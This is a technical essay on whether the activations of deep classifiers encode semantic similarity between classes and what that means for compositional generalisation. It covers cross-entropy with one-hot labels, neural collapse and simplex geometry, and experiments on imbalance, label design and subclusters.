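# Semantic structure in the activations of deep classifiers, and what it means for compositional generalisation

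## What a classifier's activations are, and the argument about composition

A deep classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. In the process it computes several long lists of numbers, called activations, which researchers study as the network's internal description of the input. A common complaint is that these descriptions encode which class an input belongs to but not how the classes relate. For example, a network can tell cats, dogs and trucks apart without representing cats as more like dogs than like trucks. Some people conclude from this that classifiers cannot handle familiar parts in new combinations. Whether that follows depends on a few technical concepts.

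### From pixels to a loss

An image enters the network as a vector of pixel values. Each layer takes the vector from the layer before, computes many weighted sums of its entries and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights. The vector a layer produces for an input is that input's *activation*, or representation, at that layer, and each entry is the output of one unit, or neuron. Bau (2024) explains in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that whole layers are worth studying because, in a network that runs only forwards, the vector at one layer fully determines everything that comes later. From here on, "activation" alone means the vector in the last layer before the class scores.

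The scores come from one more set of weighted sums. If $h$ is the activation, class $k$ has its own weight vector $w_k$ and constant $b_k$, and its score is $o_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$. The *softmax* function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{o_k}}{\sum_j e^{o_j}}$$

Scores of 3, 1, 1 and 0 for four classes become probabilities of about 0.76, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.04.

Training also needs a measure of how wrong these probabilities are. The usual recipe writes the correct answer as a *one-hot label*, a vector with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. The motive for this format is innocent. If a programmer numbered cat, chicken and dog as 1, 2 and 3, the numbers would place chickens between cats and dogs, and one-hot vectors avoid any such false ordering, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* explains. The *cross-entropy loss* then compares the label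 $y$ with the probabilities:

$$L = -\sum_k y_k \log p_k = -\log p_{\text{correct}}$$

Every term with a zero in the label drops out. If a network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.7 for "cat", the loss is $-\log 0.7 \approx 0.36$, whether the remaining 0.3 goes to "dog" or to "truck". *Beyond One-Hot-Encoding* (Perotti, Bertolotto and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point with an image labelled "spoon", for which "tea-spoon" and "shark" are equally wrong answers.

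Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights to lower the loss. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) shows that the derivative of the loss with respect to the score $o_k$ is $p_k - y_k$. For the correct class this is negative, so the score goes up. For a wrong class it is the probability that the network currently gives that class, which is positive, so the score goes down. The formula has no term for how one class relates to another.

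### Comparing activations and reading from them

Two activations $a$ and $b$ are alike when the distance $\lVert a-b \rVert$ between them is small, or when their *cosine*, $a \cdot b / (\lVert a \rVert \lVert b \rVert)$, is high. The cosine does not depend on the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. When both vectors have length 1, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos$, so each measure determines the other.

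A *similarity matrix* tabulates the similarity of every pair in a set of inputs, by cosine or by the plain inner product $a \cdot b$. Its main use is to compare a network with a hypothesis about it. Take four classes: red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares. If a network arranged its activations by meaning, red circles should resemble red squares (same colour) and blue circles (same shape) more than they resemble blue squares, with which they share neither. Counting shared attributes gives the pattern to look for:

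| | red circle | red square | blue circle | blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red circle** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **red square** | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **blue circle** | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **blue square** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The rival hypothesis is that similarity depends only on class. Its similarity matrix has one value down the diagonal and a single lower value everywhere else. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) compare the two hypotheses in *Structure Before Collapse*. They cross two colours with four shapes and give each of the eight combinations its own one-hot label, so the label for red circles has no relation to the label for red squares. They train small transformers on 800 such inputs and correlate the networks' similarity matrix with each hypothesis's matrix throughout training.

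A similarity matrix describes the overall layout of the activations. To test whether they carry a particular property, such as colour, researchers use a *linear probe*. They freeze the network, record its activations for many inputs, and train a linear classifier to predict the property from those vectors alone. If the probe succeeds on fresh inputs from every combination, the property is *decodable*. The restriction to linear classifiers matters because a sufficiently powerful readout could, by memorising, make any network that gives different inputs different vectors look compositional, as Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) point out in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*.

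### New combinations of old parts

A *factor* is one respect in which inputs vary, such as colour, and each factor takes one of several values, such as red or blue. *Compositional generalisation* means correctly handling combinations of values that never occurred in training, when each value did occur in other combinations. *Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) gives the example of understanding "red circle" from "red square" and "blue circle". *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) formally requires that the training and test distributions share no combination of values for the factors that matter to the task. Values of other factors, such as the colour of the wall behind the object, may overlap freely.

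In the four-class example, the training set contains red circles, red squares and blue circles, and the test set contains only blue squares. The network has been trained on many blue shapes and many squares, but never on a blue square. An ordinary test would contain only the combinations used in training. Such gaps are normal in real data too. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tabulated nouns against adjectives in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned web images, and found most of the cells empty. Plausible pairs such as "melted apple" hardly occur.

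A classifier with one output per class has either no unit for blue squares or a unit whose label was 0 for every training image. Training only ever lowered that unit's score, so its failure to score highest on a blue square is not evidence about the activations. Testing colour and shape separately avoids this problem. In the 2025 experiments, a single network feeds two linear output layers, one for each factor, and the score is the average accuracy over the two. Alternatively, one can fit a colour probe and a shape probe to an ordinary classifier's frozen activations, using only the three familiar classes, and then apply both probes to blue squares. In models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions, the vector for the text "a photo of a cat" can itself serve as the probe for cats.

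These procedures are not quite equivalent. With separate outputs for colour and shape, red circles and red squares share a colour label during training, so the labels already identify colour as something the two have in common. With one label per combination, red circles and red squares have no label in common.

Either way, the training data don't determine the result of the test, because every square in training was red. A colour readout that responds to "blue and round" instead of "blue" would be perfect on the three familiar classes but would classify the blue square as red. Classifying colour is much easier for a probe trained on examples of all four classes, so its success shows only that colour can be decoded from the activations.

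### Codes with parts and codes without

The suspicion that networks lack reusable parts is older than deep learning. In the 1980s the connectionists, who modelled the mind as a network of simple units, debated whether such a network should represent a thing with a single unit (a *local* code) or with a pattern over many units (a *distributed* code).

That division is too coarse. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, explains why using an example of coloured shapes from Thorpe (1989). Suppose each colour-shape pair has its own neuron. Then a red circle is (1, 0, 0, 0), a red square is (0, 1, 0, 0), and every pair of different classes has cosine 0. This is a *conjunctive code*, in which each whole combination has a separate pattern that shares nothing with the others. Now suppose the four neurons stand for red, blue, circle and square. A red circle becomes (1, 0, 1, 0) and a blue square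 becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), which is the blue part plus the square part. The inner products of these vectors are the entries in the table above. But a code can also be distributed and have no parts. Thorpe's densest code represents all his coloured shapes with only four neurons by giving each pair its own pattern.

Olah warns that a linear probe can read "red" from the code with one neuron per pair by adding up the neurons for red things, even though it seems wrong to say that this code has a feature for red.

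In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn turned the missing parts into an argument against connectionism as a theory of mind. They pointed to the *systematicity* of thought, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences comes with the ability to understand certain others. Nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". Someone who had learned English from a phrase book might understand one without the other, since each entry can be learned separately. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation was that the two thoughts, like the two sentences, consist of the same parts. On their account, connectionist models had no such structure, so the mind could not be a connectionist network at the level of its representations, though a network might still implement a system that had the right structure. Whether the codes were local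 or distributed made little difference to their argument, because spreading a representation over many units does not by itself give it constituents. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had made numerous attempts to build structured representations, so structure as such could not be the main point of disagreement.

Current tests examine a weaker version of this dispute. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, observe that Fodor and Pylyshyn made a claim about representations, while machine-learning benchmarks mostly measure behaviour. A network that fails such a benchmark may lack the structure, or may have it but be unable to use it. The examples are also easier than they were. The same words can fill either role of "loves", whereas colour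 and shape never swap roles. Weak systematicity, the lowest grade on a scale Hadley proposed in 1994, requires only that a system handle familiar words in new combinations, with each word in a position it has occupied before. The blue-square test is at about that level.

### The argument against classifiers

The observation about cats, dogs and trucks has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form, that the activations of related classes *need not* be similar, is certainly true, as a two-dimensional example shows. If cats are at (5, 1), dogs at (5, −1) and trucks at (−5, 0), a linear output layer can separate all three, and the cosine between cats and dogs is 0.92. The output layer can separate the classes just as well if they are at the corners of an equilateral triangle centred on the origin, where the cosine between any two classes is −1/2. We therefore can't tell from accuracy alone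 which layout a network has.

The strong form is that related classes do not have similar activations. Li, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Structured Semantic Embeddings for Visual Recognition*, argue that because classifiers learn from discrete labels, they treat cat, dog and bicycle as unrelated, and so cannot encode that cats are closer to dogs than to bicycles. Theoretical support comes from neural collapse, a late stage of training in which all examples of a class share one activation and all classes are equally far apart. In Zhao and colleagues' example, cars are then as far from trucks as from dogs. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the outcome as a single code word per class.

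Joined to the idea of composition, the observation yields an argument in four steps:

1. Training on one-hot labels does not reward similarity between related classes.
2. So trained classifiers lack semantic structure.
3. Compositional generalisation needs semantic structure.
4. So classifiers will fail on new combinations of familiar parts.

Li and colleagues reached a related conclusion, that a classifier needs retraining before it can recognise a new category. Recognising a new combination is less demanding, because its parts are familiar.

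One reason to think that composition needs semantic structure is that statistical learners generalise by similarity. In a compositionally structured representation, a red circle is more similar to a blue circle than to a blue square (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024, *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*), so training on one input affects the response to others that share a part with it. In a code with one neuron per colour-shape pair, the blue square is not similar to any other input. If a probe is trained only on the other three classes, the blue square's neuron is zero throughout training, so the probe doesn't learn a weight for it.

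The argument could still fail in more than one place. A network can represent related classes similarly even if its loss does not reward this, since photographs of cats and dogs have a good deal in common before any network processes them. The meaning of "semantic structure" may also change partway through the argument. For trained classifiers, it means that related classes lie close together. For composition, it might mean only that colour and shape are decodable, or that the activation of a blue square is the sum of a blue vector and a square vector. We can test all three premises by working out from the loss which arrangement of classes it favours, measuring the similarity matrices of trained networks, and checking which networks of known structure generalise to combinations withheld from training.

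## Why the training loss gives related classes no reason to be close

The cross-entropy loss does not reward similarity between related classes. Whether it favours any particular arrangement of the classes depends on whether training also keeps the activations and weights small. If it does, the best arrangement usually puts all classes equally far apart. Otherwise, almost any arrangement can give the same loss.

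### One set of predictions, many arrangements

The loss depends on an activation $h$ only through the scores $Wh + b$, where the rows of the matrix $W$ are the weight vectors $w_k$ of the classes. Take any invertible matrix $A$, replace every activation $h$ by $Ah$, and replace $W$ by $WA^{-1}$. The scores stay the same:

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) + b = Wh + b$$

The probabilities, the loss and the predicted class also stay the same for every possible input, but the similarities between activations change. The inner product of two activations goes from $h^\top h'$ to $h^\top A^\top A h'$, and the cosines change too unless $A$ only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the vectors.

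In the earlier two-dimensional example, cats were at (5, 1), dogs at (5, −1) and trucks at (−5, 0). If we divide the first coordinate by five and triple the second, cats move to (1, 3), dogs to (1, −3) and trucks to (−1, 0). If we also multiply the first weight of every class by five and divide the second by three, the network's predictions stay exactly the same. But the cosine between cats and dogs falls from 0.92 to −0.8, while the cosine between cats and trucks rises from −0.98 to −0.32, so by this measure cats are now more similar to trucks than to dogs.

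In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU units (units that replace negative numbers with zero) to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered the hidden activations of 1,024 training images until a plot of them looked like two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. A nonlinear network does not permit every matrix $A$, but one can still rescale a ReLU unit by any positive factor, duplicate it, or add units that the next layer ignores, all without changing any output. These changes were enough to produce a similarity matrix unrelated to the digits. Good performance on new data does not determine the similarity structure either, since networks with the same outputs have the same test error.

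Something other than the predictions must therefore determine the arrangement. One candidate is *weight decay*, a standard addition to training that penalises the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a unit has activation $a$ and the next layer multiplies it by a weight $w$. Only the product $aw$ affects the score, but if training penalises $a^2 + w^2$, the penalty for a given product is smallest when $a$ and $w$ are equally large, so rescaling the unit now changes the penalty. Braun and colleagues proved that, in two-layer linear networks, all solutions with the smallest total of squared hidden activations and squared readout weights have the same similarity matrix, which the training data fully determine.

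In one of their tasks, the target for each item listed the branches of a family tree to which it belonged, and the minimum-norm solution gave similar activations to items that were close in the tree. One-hot targets for different classes share no nonzero entry, so if the inputs are linearly independent, the minimum-norm solution gives activations whose inner product is zero for any two items from different classes.

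### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured which arrangement ordinary training produces. They trained 480 VGG, ResNet and DenseNet image classifiers on seven standard datasets, ranging from handwritten digits to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Within each dataset, every class had the same number of images. They trained for 300 or 350 passes through the data, continuing long after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. The weights keep changing during this time because the loss is still above zero, since the probability given to the correct class can still rise from, say, 0.9. Papyan and colleagues call this stage the *terminal phase of training*.

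During this phase they observed four tendencies, which together make up *neural collapse*. Let $\mu_k$ be the mean activation of class $k$, $\mu_G$ the mean over all training inputs, and $m_k = \mu_k - \mu_G$ the centred class mean. Let $\Sigma_W$ be the covariance of activations around their own class mean and $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class means around $\mu_G$. In the slightly sharper notation of Han, Papyan and Donoho (2022), in *Neural Collapse Under MSE Loss*, with $\dagger$ for a pseudo-inverse, the tendencies are:

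- NC1, variability collapse: $\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\Sigma_W \to 0$. The spread within each class becomes negligible compared with the spread between classes.
- NC2, convergence to a simplex: the lengths $\lVert m_k \rVert$ become equal, and the cosine between $m_j$ and $m_k$ approaches $-1/(K-1)$ for every pair of different classes, where $K$ is the number of classes.
- NC3, self-duality: $w_k/\lVert w_k\rVert - m_k/\lVert m_k\rVert \to 0$. The weight vector of each class points the same way as its centred mean.
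- NC4, nearest class centre: the class with the highest score becomes the class whose mean is closest to $h$.

NC2 is the strong form of the observation about cats, dogs and trucks, and the arrangement it describes is called a *simplex equiangular tight frame*, or simplex ETF. To see where the cosine comes from, take $K$ vectors of length 1 and suppose that every pair has cosine $c$. The squared length of their sum is $K + K(K-1)c$. A squared length cannot be negative, so $c$ cannot be lower than $-1/(K-1)$, and it reaches that value when the vectors sum to zero. A simplex ETF therefore separates equally spaced classes as widely as possible.

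With four classes, the simplex is a regular tetrahedron, for example with cats at (1, 1, 1), dogs at (1, −1, −1), cars at (−1, 1, −1) and trucks at (−1, −1, 1). Every pair has cosine −1/3. The distance from cats to dogs is $\sqrt{0+4+4} \approx 2.83$, the same as the distance from cats to trucks, $\sqrt{4+4+0}$. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the cosine is −1/999, or about −0.001, so each of the 499,500 pairs of classes is almost exactly at right angles.

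These cosines are between centred class means. In many networks the last layer produces no negative numbers, so the raw activations cannot have negative cosines. Centring does not change distances, so under NC2 cats are as far from dogs as from trucks whether or not the means are centred.

Test accuracy does not reveal such a change. In these experiments, it rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points between the first epoch without training errors and the end of training, though it fell in a few cases, including two of the three networks on ImageNet. The measured quantities approach their limits without reaching them, so how much semantic similarity remains in practice must be measured separately.

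### Why a simplex minimises the loss

To explain the pattern, Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, proposed a simplified model that drops every layer before the last. In this *unconstrained features model*, no network computes the activations from images. The optimiser chooses the activation of each training example directly, as a list of free numbers, together with $W$ and $b$. Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features*, analysed a version close to ordinary training. With $n$ examples in each of $K$ classes, it minimises

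$$\frac{1}{Kn}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(Wh_{k,i}+b,\,y_k)+\frac{\lambda_W}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_H}{2}\lVert H\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda_b}{2}\lVert b\rVert^2$$

Here $L$ is the cross-entropy loss, $y_k$ is the one-hot label of class $k$, $H$ contains all the activations $h_{k,i}$, and the constants $\lambda$ set the strength of the penalties. Zhu and colleagues argue that the activations can be treated as free variables because modern networks are large enough to approximate almost any function, and so can place the activation of each training image almost anywhere. Their reason for penalising $H$ is that small weights in the earlier layers also keep the activations small.

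They proved that if the activations have at least $K$ dimensions, every global minimum of this objective is a simplex ETF in which each class has collapsed to a point and the weight vectors line up with the class means. With more than $K$ dimensions, the objective also has no other local minima where gradient descent could get stuck.

Variability collapse is the easier half to understand. If $W$ and $b$ are fixed, the best activation for every photograph of a cat is the $h$ that minimises the loss for "cat" plus the penalty on $h$. The penalty makes this objective strictly convex, so it has exactly one minimiser, and all photographs of cats get the same activation.

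For the distances between classes, Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues (2026), in *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime*, give a short proof in a simplified setting. Suppose that each class has a single vector $x_k$ of length 1, which serves as both its activation and its weight vector. In the simplest case, the loss on class $k$ is then

$$\log\Big(e + \sum_{j \neq k} e^{\,x_j \cdot x_k}\Big) - 1$$

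Because the exponential function curves upwards, raising the similarity to one wrong class adds more to the sum than lowering the similarity to another by the same amount removes. For a given total similarity, the loss is therefore lowest when all the wrong classes have equal shares. Averaged over the classes, this total cannot fall below −1, because the squared length of the sum of all the vectors cannot be negative. The best possible arrangement is the simplex, in which every class has a total of −1, divided equally among the other $K-1$ classes.

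Arranging the four classes by meaning raises the loss. Suppose cats and dogs have cosine 0.5, as do cars and trucks, while every animal has cosine −0.75 with every vehicle. Each class's cosines with the other three still sum to −1, and such vectors exist in three dimensions. The loss is 0.67 for every class, compared with 0.58 for the tetrahedron. Given a photograph of a cat, the classifier now assigns a probability of 0.31 to "dog" and only 0.09 to "truck". Gradient descent lowers wrong scores in proportion to their probabilities, so it pushes the dog score down about three and a half times as hard as the truck score. When the vectors have a fixed length, the loss therefore penalises similarity between cats and dogs.

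The size of the activation layer also matters, since $K$ equally spaced points need at least $K-1$ dimensions. Image classifiers usually have more than enough. Zhu and colleagues cite ResNets with 512 dimensions for ten classes and 2,048 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Alcala and colleagues study layers with $d$ dimensions and between $d+2$ and $2d$ classes. Four classes in a plane, for example, settle at the corners of a square, where each class is at right angles to two others and opposite the third. The distances are then unequal, but they still don't depend on what the classes mean. Exchanging the names of two classes leaves the loss unchanged, so cats may just as well end up opposite dogs as opposite trucks.

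### The role of the optimiser

According to the theory above, any training method that gets close to the minimum should produce a simplex. Zhu and colleagues observed collapse with three quite different optimisers, including ordinary gradient descent and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. In a much larger set of experiments, with more than 3,900 training runs, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that AdamW, a close relative of Adam, did not produce collapse (*Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*). Adam adds the weight decay penalty to the gradient before adapting the step sizes, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step.

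Part of the explanation lies in the sum of all the classes' weight vectors, which is zero in a simplex. The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_k$ is $(p_k - y_k)h$. Adding this over all classes gives zero, because the probabilities and the labels both sum to 1. So in plain gradient descent, the loss never changes the sum of the weight vectors. Only weight decay shrinks it, at an exponential rate. Without weight decay, the sum can only become small relative to the weights as they grow. Adaptive optimisers rescale each entry of the gradient separately, so the terms no longer cancel. In a typical run with AdamW, the sum grew during training.

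The same experiments confirm in real networks that the loss does not determine the arrangement. Two runs differed only in momentum, which controls how much each training step continues in the direction of earlier ones. They ended with almost the same training loss but clearly different degrees of collapse.

### Different labels, different geometry

The equal spacing depends on two symmetries. One-hot labels treat all wrong classes alike, and a balanced dataset has the same number of examples of each class. If either symmetry breaks, the labels determine how the spacing changes.

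Thrampoulidis, Kini and colleagues (2022), in *Imbalance Trouble*, worked out the unbalanced case in the unconstrained features model, for penalties that shrink towards zero. Up to scale, the scores are the same however unbalanced the classes are, with $1 - 1/K$ for the correct class and $-1/K$ for each wrong one. The activations and weights come from factorising the matrix of these scores, which has one column per training example. Frequent classes fill more columns and so affect the factors more. The resulting arrangement, which they call *simplex-encoded-labels interpolation* or SELI, reduces to the simplex ETF when the classes are balanced.

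In their main example, two of four classes have 50 examples each and the other two have 5 each. Their theorem yields the following cosines between the activations:

| Pair of classes | Cosine with imbalance | Cosine when balanced |
|---|---|---|
| both frequent | −0.19 | −0.33 |
| one frequent, one rare | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| both rare | −0.65 | −0.33 |

If cats and trucks are the frequent classes and dogs and cars are the rare ones, cat activations end up more similar to truck activations than to dog activations. In the weight vectors, by contrast, rare classes are closer together than frequent ones. When Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained a ResNet on unbalanced versions of three image datasets, its geometry was closer to SELI than to the simplex, although the fit worsened as the imbalance grew. Differences in class frequency can therefore produce unequal distances between classes, so unequal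 distances alone are not evidence of semantic structure.

Labels that divide probability among classes can produce similarities that reflect meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, studied models that predict the next word, where one input can have several correct continuations. In their toy data, every sentence has the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". Several plants can complete "The organism that grows roots is", so the label for this context divides its probability among them.

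The predicted geometry comes from a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word can follow the context and 0 if it can't, and the mean of each column is then subtracted from its entries. With a vocabulary of four words and contexts that each allow two of them, the columns of two contexts have cosine 1 if they allow the same two words, 0 if they share one word and −1 if they share none. If each context instead allows a different single word, as with one-hot labels, the cosine between any two columns is $-1/(K-1)$, so the simplex is a special case.

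In the toy data, the strongest pattern in the table separates plants from animals, and the next strongest separates mammals from other animals. None of these categories appears in the labels. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) reports that small transformers trained on simple stories and synthetic text ended up with similarities close to those in the table.

Sharing probability among the wrong classes distinguishes related classes from unrelated ones only if the sharing is uneven. *Label smoothing*, a common technique, takes a little probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all classes. With four classes, a typical label might be 0.925 for "cat" and 0.025 for each of the other three. This label is no longer one-hot, but it still treats dogs and trucks alike. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (Guo, Andriopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found that networks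 trained with label smoothing collapse faster and more completely than networks trained on one-hot labels.

*The role of class encoding in neural collapse* (Massion, Makhlouf and Massart, 2026) generalises further to any set of label vectors, using the unconstrained features model with squared error as the loss. This loss is a reasonable choice, since Han and colleagues observed all four signs of collapse in networks trained with it on five image datasets. With balanced classes, variability collapse occurs whatever the labels are, but the other properties depend on the labels. For example, rotating all the label vectors together rotates the readout weights but leaves the activations unchanged, so NC3 fails. The activations therefore depend only on how the label vectors relate to one another, not on their individual entries.

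The constant $b$ changes how the activations of different classes are arranged, but they are equally spaced with or without it. Without $b$, they are at right angles to each other, as the one-hot label vectors are. If the model includes $b$ and does not penalise it, $b$ accounts for the mean of the labels and the activations form a simplex. This is also equally spaced, because centring a set of equally long vectors at right angles gives a simplex.

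It is an open question which label vectors lead to equal spacing in general. Massion and colleagues conjecture that, for balanced classes, the activations are equally spaced exactly when the label vectors are. If so, a designer who wants cats closer to dogs than to trucks has to put that relation into the labels, for instance by describing each class by its attributes.

### What the model leaves out

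In all of these results, the similarities can come only from the labels, because the unconstrained features model ignores the structure of the inputs by design, as Zhao and colleagues point out in *Structure Before Collapse*. Thrampoulidis and colleagues describe the model equivalently as a two-layer linear network in which every training example has its own input unit. All inputs to this network are therefore at right angles to each other, even two photographs of the same cat.

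Real photographs of cats and dogs look alike, and the same weights process them all, so a change to the weights that moves the activations of cats will usually move those of dogs as well. Ordinary weight decay also differs from a penalty on the activations, because it acts on the weights of the earlier layers. Braun and colleagues showed that this difference affects the similarity matrix in linear networks. In their family-tree task, the matrix depended only on the targets when they minimised the squared activations and readout weights, but on both the targets and the similarities between the inputs when they minimised the squared weights of both layers. The two solutions are the same if the inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction, but photographs don't meet these conditions.

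The best evidence that the inputs can be ignored comes from networks that Zhu and colleagues trained on randomly assigned labels. These networks collapsed too, so a large enough network can override similarities among its inputs. The random labels made this necessary by putting similar images in different classes and dissimilar ones in the same class. With real labels, a network can fit the training data without separating cats from dogs as widely as cats from trucks, and it reaches that point well before the terminal phase begins. The first premise therefore holds for the loss, but it does not imply the second, that trained classifiers lack semantic structure.

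## How much semantic similarity trained classifiers keep

Researchers were using similarities between classes in trained networks before anyone described neural collapse. In 2015, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced *knowledge distillation*, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the class probabilities of a larger "teacher". For a photograph of a BMW, the teacher may give "garbage truck" a tiny probability that is still many times larger than the one it gives "carrot", and the student can learn from the difference. One of their students never saw a handwritten 3 during training. After they corrected the constant $b_k$ for that class, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because the probability the teacher gave to "3" for each image of another digit depended on how much that image looked like a 3.

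A fully collapsed teacher could not have helped in this way, because under neural collapse every wrong class gets the same score, so the probabilities contain no information about which classes resemble each other. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton found in 2019 that label smoothing, which speeds up collapse, often makes a network more accurate but a worse teacher. Since distillation works with many ordinary classifiers, those classifiers can't have collapsed completely.

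### How close ordinary training comes to collapse

Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Collapse by Design*, measured the shortfall in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. One of their measures is the *effective rank* of the class means, which is roughly the number of directions in which the means vary. If $p_i$ is the share of the variation that lies in direction $i$, the effective rank is

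$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

A simplex of $K$ classes varies equally in $K-1$ directions, so its effective rank is $K-1$. Grouping classes by meaning lowers it. In the earlier arrangement, cats and dogs have cosine 0.5, as do cars and trucks, and every animal has cosine −0.75 with every vehicle. Three quarters of the variation lies in the direction that separates animals from vehicles, and the effective rank is 2.1 instead of 3.

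With the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the effective rank was 8.6 out of a maximum of 9 on CIFAR-10 and 57.1 out of 99 on CIFAR-100. The classes were therefore spread almost evenly on CIFAR-10 and less evenly on CIFAR-100. One would expect the uneven spread on CIFAR-100 to follow meaning, since its classes come in 20 groups of five related ones, such as aquatic mammals, although uneven spread does not have to follow meaning.

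Koromilas and colleagues attribute the lack of equal spacing to the lengths of the vectors. If weight decay acts on the readout weights, a network can lower the penalty by shrinking those weights and enlarging the activations by the same factor. This leaves the scores unchanged and brings the classes no closer to equal spacing. When the researchers fixed all lengths at 1 and compared each class's weight vector with every image in a training batch, the effective rank on CIFAR-100 rose to 99.0. So these networks can form a simplex, but the usual training recipe does not produce one.

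Equal spacing had no consistent effect on how useful the activations were for new tasks. Koromilas and colleagues froze their trained networks and fitted new output layers for eight other datasets. The average score was 67.0 after ordinary training, 70.7 with one of their new losses, and 54.6 with a method that fixes the readout weights in a simplex from the start. Both the new loss and the fixed-simplex method had brought the class means on CIFAR-100 close to a simplex.

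The signs of collapse can also appear separately. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained simple feedforward networks of many widths and depths on photographs of house numbers for 80 epochs (passes through the data). In most of these networks, the spread within classes was still larger than the spread between them. Assigning each test image to the nearest class mean was at most about 70% accurate, while the networks themselves were about 80% accurate. Yet in the widest networks the class means were almost perfectly equiangular. The cats-and-dogs question concerns the distances between class means, so a network can lack semantic similarity structure without having collapsed in any other respect. Digits are a weak test of this, though, because a 3 is about as close in meaning to one digit as to another.

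How much similarity a classifier keeps also depends on the layer. In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) examined every layer of networks trained on four ten-class datasets. They counted a layer as collapsed if differences within classes made up less than about a fifth of the total variance. In networks whose last layer had collapsed, every layer from some intermediate one onward had collapsed too. The class means came close to a simplex only in the deepest layers. In earlier collapsed layers, the angles between classes still varied, especially in convolutional networks. Relations between classes that are missing from the last layer may therefore still be present a few layers earlier.

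Language models are also classifiers, since they choose the next token (a word or part of a word) from a fixed vocabulary, but almost none of the conditions for collapse apply to them. In *Linguistic Collapse*, Wu and Papyan (2024) trained 230 small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories. The vocabulary has 29,233 tokens, and even the widest model's activations have only 1,024 dimensions, too few for a simplex. Some tokens are far more common than others. The same context can also have different continuations. For example, more than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and a comma follows only about three quarters of the time. The models went through the data at most ten times and never came near zero loss.

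Wu and Papyan nevertheless found that models moved toward collapse as they grew and trained for longer. Activations for contexts with the same next token drew closer together, and the class means spread more uniformly over a sphere. Both trends accompanied better predictions on new text. But uniformity here is an average over all pairs of tokens, so it can increase while the means for related tokens stay closer together than those for unrelated ones. The earlier results on divided labels give a reason to expect this, because contexts that share possible continuations get similar activations.

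### Structure inside a label

The variation that remains after collapse can be orderly even when it is small. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested this by training networks on labels that were deliberately too coarse. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs without regard to meaning: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. A ResNet-18 trained on these five labels was given nothing to distinguish cats from ships. By the usual measures it collapsed, with five tight clusters whose means formed a simplex.

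Each cluster nevertheless had two parts, which matched the original classes. To measure how closely they matched, Yang and colleagues reduced the activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps near neighbours together, and used a clustering algorithm to split each of the five clusters in two. They then trained a linear probe using the ten resulting clusters as labels. They used the original labels only at the end, to match each cluster to a class. The probe classified more than 93% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, about as many as a network trained on all ten labels. The two parts were still visible after 1,000 epochs.

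This is possible because collapse is measured relative to the distance between the main clusters. If two subclusters are a hundredth as far apart as the main clusters, the measures of collapse are close to their limits. A clustering algorithm can still separate the subclusters if each is narrower than the gap between them, and a probe can compensate for the small distance with large weights.

Another experiment comes closer than the one with cats and ships to showing that related things are more alike. Yang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with the 20 official groups as its only labels. Within the vehicle group, bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together but separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. Crabs and lobsters likewise mixed with each other but not with the other three kinds of invertebrate in their group. When Yang and colleagues instead merged the hundred classes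 at random, the classes within each label separated much more clearly. So the distance between two classes that shared a label depended on how much they resembled each other.

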